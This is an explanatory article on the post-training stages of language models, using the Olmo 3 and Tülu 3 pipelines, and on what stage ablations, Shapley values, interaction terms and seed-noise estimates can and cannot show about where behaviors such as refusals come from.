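# What pipeline ablations can and cannot reveal about alignment training stages

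## What are the stages of post-training, and what is a stage ablation?

Developers first train a large language model on a very large collection of documents to predict the next words in a text. The result, called a base model, can continue an essay or a computer program, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant that does these things reliably. Developers usually run it in stages, each with its own data and its own measure of a good response. Each stage starts from the weights (the numbers inside the model that training adjusts) that the previous stage produced. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint.

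A stage ablation removes one stage from such a pipeline and compares the resulting model with the one the full pipeline produces, usually by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. What the comparison can reveal depends on what the stages do, so it helps to follow one pipeline from start to finish.

### The Olmo 3 pipeline

Many developers say little about the data behind their models, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its Olmo 3 family along with the final models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, December 2025) describes every stage of training for the models, which have 7 billion and 32 billion weights. Their post-training recipe grew out of the institute's earlier *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, November 2024) and keeps the same order: supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization,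 then reinforcement learning.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data, up to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). About three quarters of the data is web pages, and most of the rest is academic papers and computer code. The model is trained to predict the next token, regardless of whether the text is a good answer.

Midtraining keeps that objective and changes the data. Olmo 3's midtraining used a further 100 billion tokens, with much more mathematics, code and question-answering than before. About 6% of this mix is instruction data (requests paired with responses), and about 8% is "thinking traces", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Some of the instruction data comes from Tülu 3's fine-tuning set, which includes examples of declining harmful requests. The base model was therefore very likely trained on some refusals before post-training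 began, so the distinction between base model and assistant is less sharp than it sounds. A final, shorter run on long documents produces Olmo 3 Base and extends the text it can handle at once from 8,192 tokens to 65,536.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to imitate example responses. Each example has a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, and training raises the probability that the model, written $\pi_\theta$, gives to that response token by token:

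$$\max_\theta \; \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still trains the model to predict the next token, but on answers chosen as good examples. The SFT dataset for Olmo 3's long-reasoning branch contains about 2.27 million examples covering mathematics, code, instruction following, chat and safety. Other models, chiefly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, generated most of the responses. Because SFT only provides examples to imitate, it has no way to mark a response as wrong.

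Preference optimization adds that missing half. The older way to do it, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two steps. Developers first train a reward model $r$, which learns from pairs of responses to give the preferred one a higher score. They then train the language model to earn high scores without drifting far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the checkpoint it started from:

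$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) \,\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The KL term measures how far the two models' output probabilities have moved apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** pursues the same goal without a separate reward model and without sampling new responses during training. It works directly on pairs, each with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$:

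$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The objective improves when the chosen response gains probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model. It can therefore improve even when both responses become less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

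What "preferred" means depends on how the developers built the pairs. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues sampled responses from four models per prompt and had GPT-4o rate each one for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The response with the highest average rating became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated response became the rejected one. For its reasoning models, the Olmo 3 team used 200,000 prompts and had a large model, Qwen3 32B, write every chosen response and a very small one, Qwen3 0.6B, write every rejected response. Nobody judged the individual pairs. Although the stage has "preference" in its name, it teaches the difference between a strong model's work and a weak model's work. It is an open question whether that difference includes anything worth calling a value.

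The third stage is **reinforcement learning (RL)**. The model now produces its own responses, called rollouts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In RL with verifiable rewards, a program scores the responses where it can. A mathematics checker compares the final answer with a reference answer, code has to pass test cases, and small functions check whether a response obeyed constraints such as a required number of paragraphs. Chat responses can't be checked this way, so another language model gives them a score between 0 and 1. Chat prompts make up about a fifth of the roughly 105,000 prompts in the reasoning branch.

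The algorithm is a modified form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ responses, and each response gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r(x, y_i) - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r(x, y_j)$$

Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct responses and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from changing any one token's probability. If all eight responses are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the group provides no training signal and the team discards it. Standard GRPO also divides the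 advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Ettinger and colleagues removed both that step and the KL penalty, so no term in their RL objective penalizes the model for moving away from the checkpoint it started from.

Two details of the data matter for ablating this pipeline. First, the SFT mix for the 7B reasoning model has about 90,000 safety prompts and the DPO mix about 12,000, while the RL mix has no safety category. Second, a stage's data can depend on the stage before it. For the 7B model, the team sampled eight responses to each RL prompt from the checkpoint about to enter RL and removed the prompts it solved more than five times, so a different checkpoint would have left a different set of prompts.

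### Three branches, and other layouts

From Olmo 3 Base the team made three kinds of model. Think is the reasoning branch just described: base, SFT, DPO, RL.

Instruct gives short answers with no thinking trace. It has its own SFT, DPO and RL stages, including training data for calling outside tools such as a search engine and preference pairs that discourage long-winded replies. Its SFT stage starts from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, so an Instruct model has been through two rounds of SFT. Researchers who propose to remove "the SFT stage" therefore need to specify which round they mean.

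RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and runs RL directly on the base model. It has separate versions for mathematics, code, instruction following and general chat, plus one trained on a mixture. It is mainly for research. Most earlier experiments of this kind began from models whose pretraining data was secret, so nobody could tell whether RL had taught a skill or brought out something the model had already memorized.

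The order SFT, DPO, RL is common in open recipes but far from universal. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace recipes from InstructGPT in 2022, which used SFT, a reward model and then RL, to the present. Llama 3, from 2024, went through six rounds that each included SFT and DPO. Several 2026 models, among them DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, follow a newer pattern in which developers train specialist models, often more than ten, and then train a single student on its own rollouts to match the relevant specialist's token probabilities. Removing a stage is much harder to define for these recipes. Llama 3 has no single DPO stage to remove, and "without RL" could mean without it in one specialist or in all of them. Olmo 3 is a convenient example partly because its stages come one after another.

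### Five experiments with one name

"Ablation" comes from medicine, where it means removing tissue. In machine learning it can also mean adding something. The Olmo 3 paper, for example, uses it for tests that add one dataset at a time to a small base mix. At least five different experiments on a pipeline of stages are called ablations.

The most literal stage ablation removes a stage and reruns everything after it. Ettinger and colleagues did this with DPO for the 7B Think model, comparing 1,000 steps of RL from the SFT checkpoint with the same amount from the DPO checkpoint. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because each run used prompts filtered for its own starting point. They also ablated an early stage by training an intermediate Instruct model with and without Think SFT first.

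Another experiment, which takes fewer resources, is to stop the pipeline early and compare the unfinished model with the finished one. This is equivalent to removing a stage only if that stage is the last one. For example, a model that stops after SFT lacks both DPO and RL, so the difference between it and the final model reflects the combined effect of both.

The easiest method is to compare the checkpoint just before a stage with the one just after, since developers already have both. The Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 papers both report SFT, DPO and final scores side by side. However, developers may choose an intermediate checkpoint with the next stage in mind. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the team ran RL from two DPO candidates, one with the best average score and one that scored slightly lower but did better in informal hands-on testing, and chose between them after RL. The DPO checkpoint in the table therefore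 may not be the model the team would have released if it had planned to stop at DPO.

Other experiments keep the stage but remove part of its data. Lambert and colleagues retrained their SFT model four times, leaving out in turn the real user conversations, the safety data, the mathematics data, and the synthetic prompts written from the viewpoint of invented personas. The Olmo 3 team ran midtraining with and without the instruction data and thinking traces, holding the total number of tokens constant. Because other text replaced the removed data, the experiment compares training on one kind of data with training on another, rather than with training on less data.

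The fifth kind replaces a stage with a different one. In one Olmo 3 experiment, the team replaced DPO with further SFT on the same chosen responses, leaving out the rejected ones. Lambert and colleagues compared DPO with proximal policy optimization, an older RL algorithm that needs a reward model, on the same prompts. In both cases the model still gets a second round of training, so the experiment compares methods rather than testing whether more training helps.

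RL-Zero skips both SFT and DPO, but it would be a poor sixth case for studying their combined effect. Its RL stage also uses different prompts, a simpler prompt template and a shorter limit on response length than the Think branch, so comparing the two couldn't separate the effects of those changes from the effect of skipping SFT and DPO.

### Two conclusions from one score drop

Suppose a team removes DPO, reruns RL, and finds that the new model refuses fewer dangerous requests than the original. The team could draw two conclusions.

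One conclusion is that DPO is worth keeping. This is an engineering judgment about this pipeline, with these other stages and this way of measuring refusals. If the score really drops without DPO and the team cares about that score, they can decide to keep DPO without knowing why it helps.

The other is that DPO is where the model learned to refuse. This claim about the behavior's origin needs much more evidence. The SFT data also contained refusals, and the midtraining data very likely did too. The same drop would appear whether DPO taught the model something new, strengthened an existing habit, protected that habit from the RL stage that followed, or changed the style of the answers so that the test counted more of them as refusals.

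People easily move from the first conclusion to the second because a drop in the score after removing a stage seems to support both. What follows is about the second conclusion, especially when the behavior is a value, meaning something the model tends to choose or favor even in situations unlike its training data.

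## What quantity does removing a stage measure?

Statisticians would call the two scores in a stage ablation potential outcomes, the results with and without a treatment. In medicine, one of the two is always hypothetical because a patient either takes a drug or doesn't. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies this framework to training and defines the effect of a stage as the final model's performance minus the performance it would have had without that stage's updates to the weights. Developers can observe both outcomes if they can afford to train a second model without the stage.

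The size of a stage's effect depends on which other stages are in place. A removal experiment measures the effect with all the others in place, which is only one of the possible choices.

### Definitions

Let $N$ be the set of all stages in a pipeline and let $T$ be any subset of $N$. Let $v(T)$ be the base model's score after it goes through the stages in $T$ in their usual order. Then $v(N)$ is the finished model's score and $v(\varnothing)$ is the base model's. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, use nearly the same notation for pieces of training data. They stress that the value of a piece of data depends on the learning algorithm, the performance metric and the rest of the data. The same is true of stages, so every number below could be different on a different benchmark.

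The leave-one-out effect of stage $i$ is the drop that a removal experiment measures:

$$L_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The effect of the stage alone is $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$, the gain from applying it directly to the base model. The incremental effect is the score after the stage minus the score just before it, with all the earlier stages applied and none of the later ones.

Interaction takes four scores. For stages $i$ and $j$, on top of some selection $T$ that contains neither:

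$$I_{ij}(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T)$$

The interaction between two stages is how much the effect of one changes when the other is present. If it is zero, the two effects add up. A negative value means they overlap, and a positive value means each stage has a larger effect when the other is present.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Imagine the stages joining the pipeline one at a time, in every possible order, and note how much the score rises when stage $i$ joins. The average of those rises is its Shapley value. With $n$ stages:

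$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

### A worked example

The scores below are invented. The pipeline has three stages: SFT (S), a preference stage (P) and RL (R).

| Stages applied | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 20 |
| S | 60 |
| P | 35 |
| R | 30 |
| S, P | 70 |
| S, R | 66 |
| P, R | 62 |
| S, P, R | 72 |

The full pipeline gains 52 points over the base model. Removing SFT lowers the score from 72 to 62, so its leave-one-out effect is 10 points. Removing the preference stage lowers it by 6 points, and removing RL lowers it by 2. These effects sum to 18 points, leaving 34 of the 52 unattributed to any stage.

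The incremental effects are 40, 10 and 2, and they must sum to 52 because each starts where the last one ended. RL has the same value on both measures because removing the last stage is the same experiment as stopping before it. The two values for SFT differ by a factor of four, but both are correct. SFT raises the base model's score by 40, while removing it from the full pipeline lowers the score by only 10.

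For the Shapley value, each row of the next table shows a different order of adding the stages and what each stage contributes when it is added.

| Order of joining | SFT | Preference | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| S, P, R | 40 | 10 | 2 |
| S, R, P | 40 | 6 | 6 |
| P, S, R | 35 | 15 | 2 |
| P, R, S | 10 | 15 | 27 |
| R, S, P | 36 | 6 | 10 |
| R, P, S | 10 | 32 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 28.5 | 14 | 9.5 |

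RL contributes from 2 to 27 points, depending on which other stages are in the pipeline. Its interaction with the preference stage also changes sign. Starting from the base model, the interaction is $62 - 35 - 30 + 20 = 17$, so the two stages together add more than the sum of their separate gains. After SFT, it is $72 - 70 - 66 + 60 = -4$, so their gains overlap slightly. A statement like "RL and preference training reinforce each other" therefore needs to specify the rest of the pipeline.

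### Stages that hide each other and stages that need each other

Overlap between stages explains the missing 34 points. *Absolute Shapley Value* (2020), a paper on pricing data, describes the extreme case, in which a dataset contains an exact copy of a training example. Deleting the original then changes nothing, however useful the example is. Two stages can hide each other's effects in the same way. If either one alone raises a model's score from 20 to 60, and both together also reach 60, each has a leave-one-out effect of zero.

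This could easily happen with refusals. In Olmo 3's Think branch, the safety prompts for SFT and DPO come from the same three collections, CoCoNot, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. If removing DPO barely changed the refusal rate, that would be weak evidence that DPO has no effect on refusals, because SFT might produce the same refusals on its own.

The opposite problem arises when stages depend on each other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a base model never writes its answers in a form the automatic checker can read. Every rollout then earns zero reward, so RL has nothing to learn from. The base model scores 10, RL alone leaves it at 10, SFT alone brings it to 15, and SFT followed by RL brings it to 50. Removing SFT lowers the final score by 40 points and removing RL lowers it by 35, so the two measured contributions add up to 75 points, even though the full pipeline gained only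 40.

For two stages $A$ and $B$ there is an exact relation:

$$L_A + L_B = \bigl[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\varnothing)\bigr] + I_{AB}(\varnothing)$$

The leave-one-out effects add up to the total gain plus the interaction, because each stage's effect includes the interaction. Here the interaction is $50 - 15 - 10 + 10 = 35$. For the two interchangeable stages it is −40, so the effects add up to zero. Both signs occur in practice. The accuracies in *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models* (2025) give an interaction of −3.7 points between SFT and DPO and +9.8 between SFT and GRPO.

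A negative interaction, however, doesn't prove that two stages teach the same thing. Suppose one stage halves a model's errors and another, trained on entirely different material, halves the remaining errors. Accuracy goes from 0% to 50% to 75%. Each stage adds 50 points alone, but removing either one in a leave-one-out test lowers accuracy by only 25. The interaction is therefore −25 points, although each stage cuts the error rate by the same factor with or without the other. Interaction depends on the scale used for the scores, and any benchmark with a maximum score will tend to produce negative interactions near that maximum.

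### Necessity and sufficiency

Leave-one-out effects concern whether a stage is necessary to the pipeline, while the effect of a stage alone is closer to a measure of whether it is sufficient. People often confuse the two when they say that a behavior "comes from" a stage.

*Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) carefully distinguishes a beneficial stage from a necessary one. The researchers trained a critic, a model that predicts how well another model's response will turn out, with and without an SFT stage before RL. The critic's error ended at 0.051 with SFT and 0.056 without. The paper concludes that SFT was "beneficial rather than necessary" in this pipeline and attributes the critic's accuracy to RL. It also reports that without SFT, the length of the critic's reasoning fluctuated a lot during training, which the error alone would not have shown.

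*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) gives exact definitions of two quantities for behaviors that either happen or don't. The probability of necessity is the chance that, in cases where both the cause and the effect occurred, the effect would have been absent without the cause. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that, in cases where neither occurred, the effect would have appeared if the cause had been present.

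If the full model refuses 90 of 100 dangerous prompts and a model trained without DPO refuses 60, the 30-point difference doesn't show how many refusals needed DPO. DPO may have turned 30 compliant answers into refusals and changed nothing else, or it may have turned all 40 compliant answers into refusals and 10 refusals into compliance. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, DPO was necessary for between 33% and 44% of the full model's refusals, and sufficient in between 75% and 100% of the cases where the other model complied.

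So DPO would be nearly sufficient, given the rest of the pipeline, and yet most of the refusals would have happened without it. "The model learned to refuse during DPO" describes that situation poorly. Epidemiologists often can't do better than the bounds, because they never observe the same person both exposed and unexposed. With models, researchers can easily close the gap between the bounds, at least for one pair of training runs, by giving both models the same prompts and counting which answers changed. A table of average scores omits this information.

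### What the Shapley value leaves out

Shapley values seem to fix two problems with leave-one-out. They add up to the total gain, and when either of two stages can replace the other, they split the credit between them, whereas leave-one-out gives neither any. Ghorbani and Zou show that, up to a constant factor, no other rule satisfies three conditions they consider fair: data that never changes the score gets no value, data with identical contributions gets equal value, and if two scores are added together, each data point's values under them are added too. In some of their tests on mislabeled data, ranking examples by leave-one-out effect found the errors about as slowly as random inspection, while ranking by Shapley value found them much sooner.

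A fair division of credit doesn't describe what a stage does. In the worked example, the preference stage gets 14 points, but a developer could never observe that gain, because adding the stage raises the score by 15, 10, 32 or 6. The 14 is a weighted average of those four gains, so it also depends on the choice of weights. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) places the Shapley value in a family of measures called semivalues, which average the same contributions with different weights. The Banzhaf value, which weights every subset equally, would give the three stages 30.25, 15.75 and 11.25 points, for a total of 57.25 instead of 52.

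The treatment of order is a more serious problem for pipelines. Each row in the table above shows the order in which the calculation adds stages, not the order in which a model was trained. The row "R, P, S" combines scores from models that all went through their stages in the usual sequence, and nobody ran RL first and SFT last. A function of a set assigns the same value to SFT–DPO–GRPO and SFT–GRPO–DPO. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained both sequences in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* because a single sequence can't separate a stage's own effect from what it inherits from earlier stages.

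Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, object on related grounds to the symmetry condition, which gives equal credit for equal contributions. They argue that if one input is known to cause another, it may deserve all the credit the two would otherwise share. Their version lets the analyst weight some orders more than others while the shares still sum to the total. With all the weight on the order S, P, R, the shares equal the incremental effects of 40, 10 and 2. This respects the sequence of training, but it gives the first stage credit for everything the later stages could also have done.

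In practice, some of the subsets may also not be worth scoring. Liu and colleagues always began with SFT because it taught their base models to put an option number where the answer belongs, which both the later stages and the evaluation required. Suppose the same were true in the worked example, so that every model without SFT scored 20 like the base model. SFT's Shapley value would rise from 28.5 to 46.7, and the preference stage's would fall from 14 to 3.7. The answer format would cause this shift, even though every pipeline that includes SFT would score the same as before, including the full pipeline at 72.

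### When leave-one-out is the right measure

Removal experiments are still useful for making decisions. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to keep RL in an otherwise fixed recipe, which scores 72 with RL and 70 without it. The developer only needs to weigh the two-point difference against the cost of running RL. The decision doesn't depend on how RL would perform on an untrained base model or on RL's Shapley value.

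*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, accordingly lists leave-one-out first among its ablation designs. It limits the conclusion to the benchmark used and warns that a clean ablation doesn't show that the components are independent. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complain that too many papers propose several changes at once without ablating them, when sometimes just one change produced the whole improvement. But they also call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method". The worked example supports this, since 10, 6 and 2 are a sound basis for a decision but a very poor account of how the model got from 20 to 72.

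Even for decisions, the measure covers only one removal at a time. In the worked example, removing SFT lowers the score by 10 points and removing RL lowers it by 2, but removing both lowers it by 37, to 35. A developer therefore has to measure the remaining stages again after each cut. Removing a stage will also probably overstate its value if developers tuned each stage with the others in place and don't retune the rest after the removal. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, chose the learning rate and the amount of data for DPO by trying several values against their evaluation suite.

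### When a stage changes the data of a later stage

So far, in defining $v(T)$, we have treated each stage as a fixed procedure. In many pipelines, though, an earlier model helps generate the data for a later stage. If developers sample the preference pairs from the SFT model, removing SFT also changes the pairs.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) discusses a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin has its own effect on the disease being treated. The drug's total effect includes the effect of the aspirin, while its direct effect is the effect it has when aspirin intake is held fixed. In this analogy, SFT is the drug and the preference data is the aspirin.

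The next table shows the scores from the two-stage version of the worked example, 70 with SFT and 35 without, and two more invented scores for when each model trains on the other's pairs.

| | Pairs from the SFT model | Pairs from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training after SFT | 70 | 62 |
| Preference training without SFT | 50 | 35 |

If the team regenerates the pairs after removing SFT, the score falls from 70 to 35, a total effect of 35 points. If it keeps the original pairs, the score falls only to 50. That 20-point drop is what Pearl calls a controlled direct effect, and the other 15 points come from the change in the pairs.

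The total effect can be split in more than one way. With the base model's pairs held fixed, SFT adds 27 points, and switching to the better pairs then adds 8. Pearl's "natural" direct and indirect effects both start from the untreated condition, which here gives 27 and 15. They sum to 42, more than the total of 35, because the better pairs help the base model more than they help the SFT model. Pearl notes that ordinary experiments usually can't measure natural effects, since that would require testing the same people twice. A developer can measure them just by saving both sets of pairs.

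The effect a real ablation measures depends on the recipe. Zhang and colleagues checked their method by skipping a stage and starting the next one from the earlier checkpoint, with the optimizer and learning-rate schedule reset. Their datasets were fixed in advance, so the total and frozen-data effects were the same. The preference pairs for Olmo 3's Think models come from two Qwen models, so removing SFT would not change those pairs. The RL prompts for the 7B model would change, because the team filtered them with the checkpoint about to enter RL. For the 32B model, the team saved compute and time by starting from the prompts already filtered for the 7B model, so removing a stage from the 32B pipeline would not change that starting set.

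In RL, a team can freeze the prompts and the rewards, but the model trains on its own rollouts. Replacing those with another model's saved rollouts would change the algorithm, so a model that skipped SFT will still train on different responses than one that didn't.

### What a stage contains besides its lesson

A training stage combines prompts, responses, an algorithm, a chat template (the fixed markup that separates the user's words from the model's) and thousands of extra weight updates. Removing the stage removes all of these at once, but a claim about values usually concerns only the content of the responses.

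A neutral stage of equal length helps to separate these. Instead of deleting the preference stage, a team could keep its prompts, responses, template and number of steps, and decide at random which response in each pair counts as preferred. Suppose that this version of the example pipeline scores 70. The 6-point leave-one-out effect then divides into 2 points that depend on the preferences and 4 that come from the rest of the bundle:

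$$72 - 66 = (72 - 70) + (70 - 66)$$

Researchers already use such controls for single rounds of fine-tuning. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) pairs 1,964 training examples with 1,964 shuffled ones, whose content belongs to the wrong task, and keeps the objective, data budget and optimizer settings the same. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) studies whether a model can pick up a preference from another model's paraphrases. Its control models train on paraphrases from a teacher with no special preference, so any side effect of the paraphrasing or the fine-tuning appears in them too.

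The control sometimes changes the conclusion. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports on fine-tuning that makes models misbehave broadly, such as training on insecure code. All but one of the harmful datasets have a control with the same prompts, domain and format but different responses. Most controls had little effect, and all but one shifted the model by 0.090 or less on the study's aggregate measure. The exception was training on secure code, which shifted Ministral-3-14B by 0.275. For that model, part of the apparent effect of insecure code may come from training on any code, secure or not.

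No training is entirely neutral, so a neutral stage has to be chosen carefully. Training on random preference labels still changes the weights. In GRPO, giving every response the same reward produces no update, which amounts to deleting the stage, while random rewards do change the model. A control can also isolate the effect of the algorithm instead of the content. The Olmo 3 team found that more SFT on responses from Qwen3 32B made its SFT model worse, while DPO with Qwen3 32B's responses as the chosen ones improved it. Extra training on good answers therefore doesn't explain DPO's gains there, and the contrast with bad answers seems to matter.

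### How many runs each design needs

Pipelines that begin with the same stages can share checkpoints. In the three-stage example, the full run already produces the models trained on S alone and on S, P. Removing SFT means training P and then R from the base model, and removing the preference stage means one more RL run. Removing RL requires no extra training. Measuring all three leave-one-out effects therefore takes three extra stage runs.

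When a two-stage pipeline ends in RL, the only extra run needed to score every subset of stages is RL on the base model. Each non-empty subset takes one stage run, starting from a smaller subset's checkpoint, so $k$ stages need $2^k - 1$ stage runs in total, including the $k$ in the full pipeline.

| Design | Extra stage runs, 3 stages | Extra stage runs, $k$ stages |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental effects | 0 | 0 |
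| Each stage alone | 2 | $k-1$ |
| Leave-one-out effects | 3 | $k(k-1)/2$ |
| A neutral version of each stage in turn | 6 | $k(k+1)/2$ |
| All subsets (interactions, Shapley values) | 4 | $2^k - 1 - k$ |
| All subsets in every order | 12 | $\sum_{j=1}^{k} k!/(k-j)! - k$ |

For a short pipeline, then, testing every subset of stages in their original order takes only a few more runs than leave-one-out. With ten stages, leave-one-out takes 45 extra runs, while testing every subset takes 1,013.

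The most expensive stage tends to come last, where sharing runs between pipelines helps least. If RL is the last of three stages, testing every subset takes four RL runs. Ettinger and colleagues' RL run for the 7B Think model took about 15 days, or about 6 after they improved their software. They write that the cost of RL kept them from ablating the full space of datasets and algorithms.

Some designs require fewer training runs. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tests four components of a software agent with 8 of the 16 possible combinations, chosen so that each component's own effect can be separated from every two-way interaction. However, the two-way interactions are mixed with each other in pairs, and each component's effect is mixed with the interaction among the other three. With only three stages, halving the combinations would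 mix each stage's effect with a two-way interaction, which would make it a poor choice for the worked example. Zhang and colleagues avoid retraining by estimating a stage's effect from records of the original run. Their bound on the error grows exponentially with the amount of training that follows the stage, so the estimate is least dependable for early stages, whose removal requires the most retraining.

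If all branches share one SFT checkpoint, any luck in that SFT run affects all of their scores, and repeating only the later stages won't reveal it.

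## Are the score drops in published ablations larger than the noise?

Developers can measure how much chance affects a training run's score by repeating the run with a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. Lambert and colleagues did this for the SFT stage of Tülu 3, their 2024 recipe. Five 8B runs had average benchmark scores between 59.8 and 60.1, while three 70B runs averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6. Only the seed differed between runs of the same size, so a gap of 2.6 points between two 70B recipes may be due to chance.

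### Tülu 3's ablations

The SFT data ablations used the 8B model. The table shows the average of 12 scores after each removal and the benchmark whose score fell most.

| Data removed | Average | Drop | Hardest-hit benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | – | – |
| Real user conversations | 58.9 | 1.2 | AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality): 12.4 to 7.5 |
| Persona prompts | 58.6 | 1.5 | IFEval (following precise instructions): 72.8 to 53.6 |
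| Mathematics | 58.2 | 1.9 | GSM8K (school mathematics): 76.2 to 64.1 |
| Safety | 58.0 | 2.1 | Safety tests: 93.1 to 74.7 |

Even the smallest drop is four times the full spread of the five seeds, so these effects are real unless the reduced datasets make training much less stable. They are also narrow, with the safety tests accounting for 1.5 of the 2.1 points lost without safety data. Without the persona prompts, the lower IFEval score alone reduces the average by 1.6 points. That is slightly more than the whole drop, so the other 11 scores rose a little on balance. Some of the persona prompts train the model on exactly the kind of instruction that IFEval tests.

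Lambert and colleagues trained the 8B model with DPO on various mixes of preference data and got average scores from 60.54 to 62.27. The 1.73-point gap between the best and worst mixes is large compared with the SFT seed spread, but the best two mixes are only 0.28 apart, which is about the gap between the highest and lowest scores from five SFT runs that differed only in seed. So the team had good reason to avoid the worst mix but little reason to prefer the best mix over the second best. The noise estimate comes from SFT, however, and DPO may be more or less noisy.

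In the stage-by-stage results, DPO raised the average by about 4 points at 8B and 3.3 at 70B, and RL then added 0.4 and 0.1. Each RL run started from a finished DPO checkpoint, so luck in the SFT run affects both scores and largely cancels out. The relevant noise is the variation between RL runs from the same checkpoint, which repeating SFT with different seeds doesn't measure. Without repeated RL runs, a gain of 0.1 is no evidence that RL helped the 70B model's average.

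Repeating runs would not reveal overfitting to the benchmarks used during development. Lambert and colleagues compared their SFT, DPO and final checkpoints on the benchmarks that guided their decisions and on a separate set that did not. They concluded that they had partly overfitted to MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, because some of their progress on it did not carry over to held-out mathematics benchmarks. Such a gain can appear with every seed and still mislead developers about what a stage taught.

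### Olmo 3's stage comparisons

Ettinger and colleagues report gains at each stage of the Olmo 3 Think branch. They ran every post-training stage several times, but mainly to try different learning rates and other settings. These runs can't replace repeats with different seeds, because any difference between two of them reflects both the settings and chance. Each reported gain is the difference between two checkpoints, each of which the team selected from several runs of its stage.

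The team dealt with noise more directly when developing the base model. To save compute, it made many decisions using small models, which often score no better than chance on hard tasks or differ by less than the benchmark noise. It averaged scores over groups of tasks that test similar abilities, developed substitute metrics for small models, and either added test examples to noisy tasks or dropped them. For the 32B model, it ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the two models, which probably averages out some of the random variation between runs. These steps make the scores more reliable, but they don't provide an error bar for the effect of SFT, DPO or RL.

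### How many runs does a one-point difference need?

Suppose a team wants to know whether removing a stage changes the average by $\delta$ points. It trains $n$ models with the stage and $n$ without, and compares the two means. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, the usual approximation for the number of runs per arm is

$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

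The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ points.

The three 70B runs have a standard deviation of about 1.33, so detecting a one-point difference takes about 28 runs per arm, or 56 in total. Detecting a half-point difference takes four times as many, about 111 per arm. Ettinger and colleagues spent about nine days post-training the 32B Think model, including the sweeps over settings, and 56 such efforts in a row would take well over a year. At 8B, the standard deviation can't be much above 0.16, given the range of the five scores. The same formula then gives less than one run per arm for a one-point difference, but a team needs at least two to measure any spread, so two per arm are enough.

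The figure of 28 is itself very uncertain because it relies on a standard deviation estimated from only three runs. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.69 to 8.4, so the number of runs needed could be as low as 8 per arm or as high as 1,100. The safest conclusion is that a single pair of 70B runs can't establish a one-point effect. This comparison covers only one recipe and eight runs, so it's too early to say that larger models are noisier in general.

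Besides the random seed, the choice of test questions adds noise, because a benchmark is only a sample of the questions it could have contained. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a model that gets 80% of them right has a standard error of about 1.1 points from this source. Testing the full and ablated models on the same problems removes part of this error from the difference between their scores, since some problems are hard for both. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces it further, but training more seeds does not.

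### Choosing the best of many runs

When a team tries several options and reports the best score, noise biases that score upward. Suppose ten data mixes are equally good and each gets one training run. On average, the best score will be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean of the ten. That is an apparent improvement of about 2 points with the 70B seed noise, and at most a quarter of a point with the 8B noise.

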